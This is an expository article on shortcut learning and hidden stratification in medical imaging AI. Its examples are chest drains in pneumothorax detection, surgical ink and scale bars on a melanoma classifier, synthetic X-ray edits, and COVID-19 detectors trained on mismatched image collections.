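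The simulation involved no real doctors, but later work suggests that doctors do make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the statistical model that best fitted the results, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own information.

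According to the team's analysis, giving the AI's advice too little weight could not by itself make the AI harmful, but ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's could. In that experiment, overlap could arise because both were using the same X-ray. A model that also picks up the patient's history would add to it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically what happens when a person always ignores overlap. When there is little overlap, the AI's advice helps. When there is a moderate amount, advice from a strong system still helps, but advice from a weak one makes decisions worse. When overlap is high, the best choice is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone, rather than show the person the AI's advice.

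A doctor cannot easily correct for the overlap, because a risk score does not show how much of it came from the bone. Badgeley and colleagues suggested explicitly giving the model the patient's details, so that the software could show the contributions of the image and the records separately. They were less concerned about software that works without a doctor, arguing that it can benefit from patient and hospital variables even if nobody knows it is using them. That is true only while the hospital keeps the same scanners and sorts patients the same way. If it moves its emergency machine to the outpatient clinic, the model's predictions could become wrong even though the patients' hips have not changed.

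### Readable is not the same as used

The scanner model's AUC of 1.00 shows that a classifier can identify the scanner from the image, but not that the fracture model used that information. The network that converted Mount Sinai's X-rays into numerical features had been trained on everyday photographs, never on X-rays, so the features revealed the scanner without any training to predict fractures. The evidence that the fracture model used confounders comes from the matched sets.

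Researchers often blur this distinction when they test a trained network. A common method is to freeze the network, replace its final layer, and train the new layer to predict something else, such as the patient's race. If it succeeds, the researchers may conclude that the disease model uses race. Glocker and colleagues argue that this does not follow. For example, if a network sorts coloured shapes by colour, a new layer that weights the network's numbers differently may be able to sort the same pictures by shape, even though shape has no effect on the original decision. They compare the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a feature must be readable for the network to use it, but the network may not use every readable feature.

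Compton and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a disease model's internal numbers. The same caution applies here, because the disease model may not have used that information in its predictions. Their better evidence that it did comes from its errors, which were mostly on patients whom a hospital shortcut would misclassify.

The frozen-network method may be more informative for comparing models. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports that models trained on biased data encoded more information about a sensitive patient characteristic when it was easier to read from the images. Models trained on unbiased data showed no significant association. The researchers took this as a sign that these models did not exploit the characteristic, though the lack of a significant association is fairly weak evidence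 of that.

When Badgeley and colleagues added the ten image numbers to the combined patient and hospital variables, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. This gain is hard to explain if the image model could not detect fractures at all, though the image may have filled in facts missing from the records. The ten numbers may also have contained some information about the bone that the image-only model gave little weight because the confounders predicted the label better.

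The knee experiment by Hill, Koback and Schilling avoids the problem because a knee X-ray contains no sign of whether the patient abstains from beer or refried beans. According to Witherspoon's *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025), they used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. The patients had reported their eating and drinking habits when they enrolled in a study of arthritis. The models reached AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, so they must have used confounders. The researchers could establish this without a matched test set.

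The scores alone do not show which confounders the models used. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier paper on the same X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical site with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between sites. They described the site as a potential shortcut, since a model's ability to identify the site does not prove that it uses the site to make other predictions. Some of the beer model's success might instead come from the patient's sex, if men and women differ both in their knees and in how many of them avoid beer.

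When the team removed some clues, the knee models began to use others that had been detectable all along. A matched test result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A developer who removes a shortcut and retrains the model has to run the test again, and match on variables that made no difference the first time.

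## Collapsed lung and the chest drain

A matched test can balance only recorded variables. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the variable that mattered was the presence of a chest drain, which was plainly visible in the X-rays but not recorded in the dataset's labels.

A pneumothorax occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The lung shrinks away from the wall, and on an X-ray its edge may appear as a thin line with only air outside it. Doctors sometimes only monitor a small pneumothorax, but the condition can be life-threatening. A common treatment is to insert a chest drain, which lets the air out. A drain on the X-ray normally means that treatment has already started.

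Software would be most useful before the drain is inserted. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that X-rays showing a pneumothorax at a Munich university hospital waited an average of 90 minutes for a radiologist's report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A program that moved urgent images to the front of the queue could save much of that time if it could recognise a pneumothorax in a patient who did not yet have a drain.

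### A higher score on treated patients

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined Zech's public copy of CheXNet, a CNN trained on the NIH images to detect 14 findings. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score cases with and without drains separately. The sensitivities in the table come from the longer version that Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published under the same title in 2020.

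| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The model missed 15% of untreated collapsed lungs and 1% of treated ones, even at a threshold so low that it wrongly flagged half of the images without a collapsed lung.

The team reported that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who no longer needed a diagnosis. The published scores suggest a somewhat lower share, though still a majority. If the team compared both groups with the same images of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. An overall AUC of 0.87 would then mean that about 59% of cases had drains, while the sensitivities suggest about 64%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World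 Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set, or 63%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A model does badly on a subgroup that nobody has labelled, and its good overall score hides the failure. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give the example of an aggressive type of tumour that makes up 5% of cancers. A model could miss all of these tumours and still have a sensitivity of 95%.

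Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut. The Adelaide hip fracture model, which passed the matched test, detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 that Oakden-Rayner labelled as subtle. Those fractures were harder to see. Untreated pneumothoraces could be harder to see too, since radiologists often miss small ones, according to the 2020 version of the study. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 alone therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the drain.

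Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, separated the effect of the drain from that of the pneumothorax's size. They tested a public version of CheXNet on about 6,250 X-rays from Munich, all taken with the patient lying down and labelled for drains and for the width of the gap between the lung and the chest wall. When only the pneumothorax cases had drains, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the width of the gap. When only the comparison images had drains, it was between 0.48 and 0.59. Even for gaps of more than 2 cm, which are not subtle, it fell to 0.55. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain that fall, so the model must have been relying heavily on the drain.

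### Three ways to look for a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner found the drains by reviewing errors, one of three methods that the team compared.

The most thorough method is to decide in advance which subgroups matter and label all of them in the test set. The team calls this schema completion. It takes a lot of expert time, and each subgroup needs enough cases for a reliable score. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, whose developers tested their model on only three broad ones. The method also misses any subgroup the experts leave off the list. Someone listing the types of pneumothorax could easily think of sizes and causes but forget treatments.

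To keep the work manageable, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest that professional bodies write one list of subgroups for each medical task, and that developers test only the subgroups that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be difficult for a model. The developer of a pneumothorax detector would have to report its performance on patients without drains. If the existing test set contained enough such patients, the only extra work would be labelling.

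Reviewing errors by eye takes less work because the reviewer only labels a subgroup after noticing a problem with it. It can also reveal subgroups nobody had thought of. But the reviewer has to recognise a pattern in the errors, and a rare subgroup may produce too few to form one, even if the model gets every case wrong. A radiologist can spot a drain, but probably no human reviewer would notice the faint traces that let Dack and Dai's network identify the source of an X-ray.

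The third method automates some of the searching with clustering. The team used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort all the pneumothorax cases in the test set into groups for which the CNN's internal numbers were similar. They tried two, three, four and five groups. Each time, they considered only groups of more than 100 images and picked the two with the most different error rates. From these pairs they kept the one whose groups were furthest apart.

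In the high-error group, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Anyone comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. But a person would have had to make that comparison, because the algorithm only groups images and doesn't identify what they have in common. The team also already knew about the drains, so this was an easier test than searching for an unknown fault.

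The same procedure failed on MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing worn joints, but clustering did little to separate them. Implants made up 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, while worn joints made up 12% and 8%. Clustering can only separate subgroups that the network already represents differently, so finding no suspicious groups is not good evidence that a model is sound.

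### A shortcut that works at every hospital

External testing can expose a model that relies on one hospital's side markers, but it may miss one that relies on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Such a model can keep its high score at a new hospital while being of little use to patients who haven't been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that it could win regulatory approval, because a test set full of treated patients may accurately reflect a hospital's patients.

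*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes the same difference between cases with and without drains in X-rays from Stanford in which two data science students had labelled the drains. The correlation between drains and pneumothorax also held in Munich, where 73% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 13% of the other images. By the formula used earlier for the pneumonia study, a program that detected drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would have an AUC of 0.80 on the Munich images. CheXNet's AUC on the same images was between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on the size of the pneumothorax.

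An external test can sometimes reveal this shortcut. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 X-rays from Munich's emergency unit, where most patients have not yet been treated. None of the images showed drains or other foreign material. The AUC was 0.72, well below the 0.89 that CheXNet's developers had reported. Trainee radiologists, with their readings combined, scored 0.96 on these images, and trainees from other specialties scored 0.84. So the external test worked when the researchers used images taken before treatment, or when they labelled the drains. With an ordinary sample from the hospital's archive and no drain labels, they would have got a middling score without being able to explain it.

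### A commercial model that passed

The best evidence that a model can avoid this fault comes from a study of Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays. The maker later petitioned the FDA to let some imaging software skip review before sale. Seah, Tang and colleagues reanalysed the product's results on 2,557 chest examinations in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (BMJ Open, 2021). Some examinations came from a private radiology provider in Australia and the rest from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each examination and could consult the patient's earlier and later images and any chest CT reports.

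The team calculated the AUC for all the examinations and for four subgroups, each of which excluded a possible clue to pneumothorax or differed in the patient's position. They counted a subgroup as no worse than the whole if the confidence interval for the difference ruled out a fall in AUC of more than 0.05. The table gives the results for simple pneumothorax, meaning one that has not pushed the heart and windpipe to the other side.

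| Examinations | Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Difference from all (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | – |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | +0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | +0.002 (−0.003 to 0.006) |
| No fractures or removed ribs | 130 | 0.979 | −0.001 (−0.005 to 0.003) |
| Patient lying or half sitting | 64 | 0.968 | −0.013 (−0.030 to 0.001) |

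No subgroup did significantly worse than the full set. Results were even higher for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind that pushes the heart aside, at 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains, though from only 49 cases.

A margin of 0.05 is generous for a model this accurate. It would have allowed the AUC to fall from 0.981 to 0.931, at which point the model would have ranked more than three times as many pairs of patients wrongly. In practice this hardly matters, because the measured differences were much smaller. The most convincing figure is the AUC of 0.986 without drains. The team had removed every examination with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, so the model could not have gained anything from detecting drains.

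The study is less informative about false alarms. About 180 examinations showed a drain but no simple pneumothorax, and Seah and colleagues did not report how the model scored them as a group. A model could be excellent at finding untreated cases and still raise too many alarms for patients whose lung has already re-expanded, though that would be much less dangerous than missing untreated cases.

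The study's lack of independence is a bigger concern. Annalise.ai, the maker, paid for it, and nine of its eleven authors worked for the company as employees or on secondment. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who declared no competing interests and had more reason than most to look for this fault. The test patients also came from the same population as the training data, although no patient appeared in both. This is less of a weakness than usual for a shortcut that works at every hospital, because the drain-free subgroup tests for it, but it leaves open whether an AUC of 0.98 would hold elsewhere.

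Seah and colleagues credit the result to the training labels. Drains were one of the 124 findings, so the network had to learn to tell a drain from a pneumothorax. AUC fell most in the subgroup defined by the patient's position, the only subgroup not based on one of those findings. This only weakly supports their explanation, since a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

Other teams have tried different ways to make models rely less on chest drains. In the Munich study by Rueckel and colleagues, which involved staff from the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, experts outlined the collapsed area in every pneumothorax image used for training. An earlier version of the model, trained with outlines for about half of these images, had an AUC of 0.60 for cases without drains and 0.77 for cases with them. The final version scored 0.83 and 0.89, though some of the improvement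 may come from its use of images from a wider range of hospitals. Outlines direct the network to the disease without anyone having to know which shortcuts to guard against.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a doctor who knew about the drain problem asked an AI coding agent for a pneumothorax model that would not depend on drains. The NIH training images had no drain labels for this purpose, so the agent trained a separate drain detector to supply them and then balanced the training data. On images without drains, the new model did better in all five test collections than a model built without the doctor's request, and at a hospital in Nagoya its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the other model. At its default threshold, it still missed about a third of pneumothorax cases without drains.

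A shortcut can also dominate a model's score without erasing what the model has learned about the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a CNN on X-rays in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases had drains and three-quarters of the others did not. The AUC was 0.995 on test images with both a drain and pneumothorax or neither, but 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images with only one of the two. They then rescaled the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, which brought the AUC to 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The test set had only 100 images, and the fix requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

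### MedCLIP and other models trained on reports

Many newer models learn from radiologists' written reports as well as from images. One common method, CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together so that an X-ray and a matching description produce similar lists of numbers. A user can then test for a disease by checking whether the image's numbers are closer to those for a phrase naming the disease or to those for a phrase meaning "no findings".

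*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-based models on NIH images. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on pneumothorax cases with drains than on those without, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset, so its lack of a gap is not reassuring.

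Pedersen and colleagues studied one of the five, MedCLIP, in more detail in 2026. They kept its image network fixed, attached 17 simple classifiers, or probes, at successive depths, and trained them on NIH images to detect pneumothorax. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in CheXNet.

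The small gap doesn't show that MedCLIP is less dependent on drains. The team's counts split all the test images by whether they show a drain, including those without a pneumothorax, so each AUC seems to compare images that either all have drains or all lack them. Recognising a drain doesn't help a model within such a group. The comparison does show that the probe could detect pneumothorax fairly well without that help, as the drain-free result showed for Annalise CXR. To find out whether a drain raises the score, the team would have needed to mix the groups, as Rudolph and colleagues did in Munich.

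Pedersen and colleagues based their case for a shortcut mainly on how the probes' confidence (the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5) changed with depth. Earlier experiments with artificial marks had found that confidence jumps in the later layers when a network relies on a small, distinct object. MedCLIP's confidence on pneumothorax images did jump late, but it did so whether or not the image contained a drain. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains, but this is suggestive at best because the measure doesn't show whether the model was leaning towards disease or away from it.

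The drain labels were also poor. People labelled the pneumothorax cases by hand, but a CNN labelled the rest and marked 46% of them as having a drain. That is hard to believe, since only 13% of bedridden patients in Munich had one. The CNN also missed drains, which the team found in three of the five images they examined closely. Sourget and colleagues used labels produced in the same way, so the same errors may affect their results.

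Models that answer questions in ordinary language can fail more crudely. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two of the models tested identified none of 432 pneumothorax cases from the NIH collection. For one of these X-rays, both gave fluent anatomical reasons for calling the lung normal. An explanation can be more useful when it names the shortcut, as in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), which describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and cited the chest drain when the researchers asked for its evidence.

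## Surgical ink and a melanoma device approved in Europe

Researchers can test how surgical ink affects a program by photographing a mole, drawing next to it with a surgical marker and photographing it again. The pneumothorax studies had to compare patients who had chest drains with patients who did not, because researchers can't put a drain into a healthy person to test a program.

Dermatologists at Heidelberg University tested Moleanalyzer pro, a product that the German company FotoFinder already sold in Europe. It uses a convolutional neural network to analyze dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs taken through a lens held against the skin. It scores each mole from 0 to 1 based on how closely it resembles known skin cancers. The product has a CE mark in class IIa, the second-lowest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices, according to NICE's *Artificial Intelligence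 technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2023). NICE advises England's National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use.

### The same mole, photographed twice

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested the CNN on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They photographed each lesion without ink and again with a mark in gentian violet, the dye in surgical skin markers, then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink.

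| Images | Specificity | Benign moles wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Melanomas missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 95.7% | 1 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 100% | 0 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 100% | 0 of 23 | 0.993 |

If the team had instead compared inked and uninked images of different patients from the hospital's archive, higher CNN scores for the inked moles would have proved little about the effect of the ink. Surgeons draw on moles they are about to remove, and they tend to remove the ones that look dangerous, so the inked moles would probably deserve higher scores. A matched test set would not solve this, because no archive records everything that makes a doctor suspicious.

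All of this stays the same when both pictures show the same mole, whether or not anyone recorded it. The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. It may also have cleared some moles that were flagged without it. But even if it cleared all 17 of the original false alarms, 58 other moles would have gone from cleared to flagged, and chance would almost never produce such a split.

Two photographs of the same mole also differ in small ways unrelated to ink. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a later study by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues in the Heidelberg group, measured how much these differences affect Moleanalyzer pro. They took 2,744 images of 385 skin lesions, varying the zoom and rotation or repeating the photograph. The product changed its classification of a lesion about 7.5% of the time. In the ink test, at least 38% of the benign moles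 changed from cleared to flagged. The two studies tested different versions of the product, but ordinary variation between photographs is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, much less than the specificity, because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left most of the ranking intact. A developer who compared only AUCs would have seen this modest decline, but doctors use the product with a fixed threshold, at which it wrongly flagged more than half of the inked benign moles.

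Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the uninked ones. If ink had been the only problem, the two counts should have been about the same. Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin had been raising the scores, or perhaps the CNN works better when the mole fills more of the picture. The experiment can't separate these explanations because cropping changes both.

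The team's heat maps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings, which makes it less likely that another difference between the photographs, such as lighting, caused them. Researchers dispute how far such maps can be trusted, but here the paired scores already strongly supported the same conclusion.

### Why the CNN reacted to ink

Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink had been more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training images, and that the CNN had therefore learned to associate ink with melanoma. This is plausible, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study of another skin cancer model, also mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions. But their explanation remains an inference, because a paired test measures a finished model's response to ink and can't show how the model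 learned it.

Another possibility is that the CNN may have mistaken violet ink for the blue-white areas inside a mole, which are one of the signs of melanoma that dermatologists look for. The ink would still cause errors, but it would not be a shortcut in the strict sense, because it need not have predicted the label in the training data. To settle the question, someone would have to count the inked images among the melanomas and the benign moles in a training set of more than 120,000 pictures. Retraining the CNN with ink equally common in both groups and then repeating the test would be even more convincing.

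The remedy depends on the cause. If the CNN learned from its training data to associate ink with melanoma, balancing the data should help. If it confuses ink with a real sign of melanoma, it needs to be trained on inked benign moles even if the original data were balanced.

### False alarms and missed cancers

According to FotoFinder's statement of intended use, the device is for dermatologists who want more information before deciding on a biopsy. A false alarm could therefore lead to an unnecessary excision. Without ink, the CNN flagged 39 of the 130 lesions, and 22 of those (56%) were melanomas. With ink, it flagged 81, of which 23 (28%) were melanomas. In most clinics, a smaller share of flagged lesions would be melanomas, because melanomas made up 18% of the test set and are usually much rarer. NICE reports that only about 6% of urgent UK referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out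 to be cancer of any kind.

The harm depends on when a doctor uses the software. A surgeon usually draws on the skin after deciding to operate, so a high score doesn't change the decision. The risk is greater if someone has marked a mole for another reason, for example to find it again among dozens of others.

The opposite error, missing a melanoma because it has no ink, would be more dangerous. A model that learns to associate ink with melanoma may also learn that a mole without ink is probably harmless. Doctors most need help with melanomas that nobody has yet decided to remove, and these have no ink, just as an undiagnosed collapsed lung has no drain. The Heidelberg test showed little sign of this problem, since the CNN flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink. But with so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 99.2%.

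Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but probably at the cost of missing more melanomas without ink.

### Scale bars

The group next tested scale bars, the small rulers that many dermoscopes add to a picture. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally placed six manufacturers' scale bars on images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Adding the bars digitally allows a cleaner comparison than ink, because it requires no second photograph and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

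Without a scale bar, the CNN wrongly flagged 13 benign moles and missed 3 melanomas. Two of the six scale bars did not significantly reduce specificity. The other four reduced it from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. With each of those four, the CNN flagged at least 60 of the 107 benign moles, and with the worst one it flagged all 107. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7%, so the CNN missed at least one melanoma even with that bar. Two of the bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing.

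By this time the CNN's training set had grown from more than 120,000 images to more than 150,000, but objects next to the mole evidently still affected its results. The study did not repeat the ink test, so it does not show whether ink was still a problem. The group had already advised doctors to avoid ink in images meant for a CNN, and it now advised them to avoid scale bars too, unless the developer had taken specific measures against their effects.

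### What the manufacturer and the authorities did

In its user manual for version 6.1 of the product, FotoFinder (2024) tells doctors not to use the AI score for a mole within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)". Surgical ink is surely a marking, though the manual doesn't name it there. The rule applies to the skin, so a doctor who crops the ink out of the picture still breaks it, even though cropped images gave the best results in 2019. FotoFinder does not say that it added the rule in response to the Heidelberg study.

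The list of contraindications does not include scale bars, although FotoFinder explains elsewhere in the manual how to calibrate measurements using a lens that puts a scale in the image. That scale may be harmless, as two of the six in the 2021 study were, but a doctor cannot tell from these instructions.

FotoFinder's list of foreseeable misuses also includes a doctor requesting a score for an image that breaks the rules because of body hair, a visible tattoo or the size of the mole. The software evidently doesn't block all such requests, so safety depends on the doctor remembering the restriction. The company offers a heat map to help doctors notice when something other than the mole has affected the score, but only with the online version of the algorithm.

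Other makers give similar instructions. SkinVision's *Instructions for use* advise users of its phone app not to photograph a spot that contains foreign matter, such as marker ink. NICE's 2023 document lists tattoos among the exclusions for DERM, a British product that also analyses dermoscopic images. These warnings are sensible, but they don't change how the models respond to ink.

It is unclear whether ink still misleads Moleanalyzer pro. NICE reported in 2023 that FotoFinder updated the online algorithm continuously and the offline one once a year, so the version that Winkler and colleagues tested in 2018 is long outdated. Two clinics may also be using different versions at the same time. The repeat-image study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested a more recent version but did not vary the ink.

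There appears to be no record of regulatory action over the ink finding. Germany's device regulator, BfArM, publishes manufacturers' safety notices to customers, such as *Urgent Field Safety Notice for DermaFC by Magnosco GmbH*, about another company's skin device. A web search found no such notice for Moleanalyzer pro, but it may have missed records held by authorities in other countries. NICE's committee left the product out of its assessment in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) because FotoFinder does not intend it for sorting urgent referrals, a reason unrelated to the ink finding.

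### Paired tests on chest X-rays

Paired tests are harder to run when the feature of interest is inside the body. Researchers cannot, for example, give a patient an enlarged heart and take a second X-ray. *RoentMod* presents free software that produces an artificial second X-ray instead.

The software combines two existing image generators. One, RoentGen, was trained on chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital to produce images that match phrases such as "right upper lobe mass". The other can alter an existing image. The software adds noise to a real X-ray and then removes it, guided by the requested phrase, which should produce the same chest with one new finding. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card, so it is practical to test a model on thousands of pairs.

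Two readers checked 800 edited images, made from 100 normal X-rays, without knowing what the software had been asked to add. They judged 93% realistic, though that figure may be too high because no real X-rays were mixed in for comparison. For six of the eight findings, the requested abnormality was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because the software added them less reliably.

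The team then tested four public models that score X-rays for many diseases at once. Two were foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. For each normal X-ray, the team compared the model's scores before and after adding one finding, converting them to percentiles to make the models comparable. Adding one disease changed the scores for all the others in every model. In the foundation model Ark+, the least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In the other foundation model, ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. The team concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, so a generally sicker patient gets higher scores for everything.

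That conclusion depends on the software changing only what the team asked it to change, and it often changed more. An enlarged heart that the team had not requested appeared in 35% to 50% of the edits for most findings, and in 92% of the edits that added fluid in the lungs. A model that gives such an image a higher score for an enlarged heart is right. The rise in hernia scores is better evidence of a shortcut, because hernias were not among the common side effects that the readers reported.

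The team acknowledges that the edits may also contain changes too subtle for people to see. Noise added to an X-ray can alter the whole picture, whereas a drawn line stays where the researcher puts it. RoentGen may also have learned shortcuts. If the Boston patients with fluid in their lungs were mostly X-rayed in bed, asking for fluid could also make the image look like a bedside X-ray. Both foundation models tended to report fluid in the lungs on edited images whatever the team had added, which could be due to a shortcut in the models or a trace left by the editor. Passing normal X-rays through the editor without requesting a disease would help to tell the two apart, but *RoentMod* compared edited images with untouched originals.

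The software may be more useful for training than for testing. The team trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher in internal tests than that of a similar model trained only on real NIH images. In external tests it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings, although models trained on much larger collections still did better. Adding one disease to an image also had much less effect on the new model's scores for other diseases. That result is less persuasive than the external one, because the same software made both the training and test images, and the model may have learned to ignore traces the software leaves.

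Each synthetic X-ray was meant to show only one added disease, and training on these images also made the new model tend to underestimate a disease when the patient also had another, as the sickest patients often do.

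## COVID-19 detectors built from mixed image collections

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers introduced a shortcut into their training data by taking X-rays of COVID patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Side markers, chest drains and surgical ink, by contrast, were already in hospital images.

Teams building COVID-19 detectors had few alternatives to mixing image collections, because the disease was new and hardly any hospitals had released images. The main public source of COVID X-rays was a GitHub repository that Cohen and colleagues had compiled from scientific papers and websites. It held only 144 frontal X-rays in April 2020, when Maguolo and Nanni (2020) examined it for *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. For X-rays without COVID, most teams used much larger collections from before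 the pandemic.

Maguolo and Nanni describe several of these combinations. Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID X-rays from the repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and reported an accuracy of 98%. The Kaggle images were all of children, so a model could have done well just by telling children from adults. Castiglioni and colleagues instead collected their own X-rays, 250 with COVID and 250 without, and their models had an AUC of 0.80. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but one would expect a gap like this if the mixed collections made the task too easy.

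In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a score based only on the hospital had an AUC of 0.86. If every COVID image comes from one collection and every non-COVID image from another, a score based only on the collection has an AUC of 1.0. A model can then classify every training image correctly by identifying its collection, and no counterexample in the training data raises the model's loss for doing so.

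### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) of the University of Washington investigated what such models learn. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that most developers had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models themselves. The team therefore built a representative CNN from those instructions, varied it, and eventually audited hundreds of versions. Their results apply more to the general method than to any particular published model.

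The researchers assembled two datasets, trained models on each and tested them on both. The first dataset followed the usual approach, with COVID images from the GitHub repository and the rest from the NIH. The second was meant to be better matched, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. The image counts and AUCs below are from the study's 2020 preprint.

| Training dataset | Source of COVID images | Source of other images | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
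|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and NIH | GitHub repository (408 images) | NIH (112,120) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (1,596) | PadChest (96,270) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Source and diagnosis coincided completely in the second dataset but not in the first, where about a quarter of the GitHub images showed patients without COVID.

The university's Allen School of computer science reported that accuracy fell by half on outside data (*Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on "shortcuts"*). More precisely, the margin above guessing fell by about half for the first dataset, from 0.49 to 0.26, and by about 60% for the Valencia models.

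DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data, so the size of the network did not explain it. The drop might also have come from doctors choosing unusually clear cases of COVID for their papers, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal, but the gap remained when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID.

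### Markers, arrows and shoulders

The team used heat maps to look for the features behind the scores. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The maps also highlighted arrows, which appeared only in the GitHub images. An arrow in a published X-ray usually marks something the authors want readers to notice, so it reflects a diagnosis that someone has already made.

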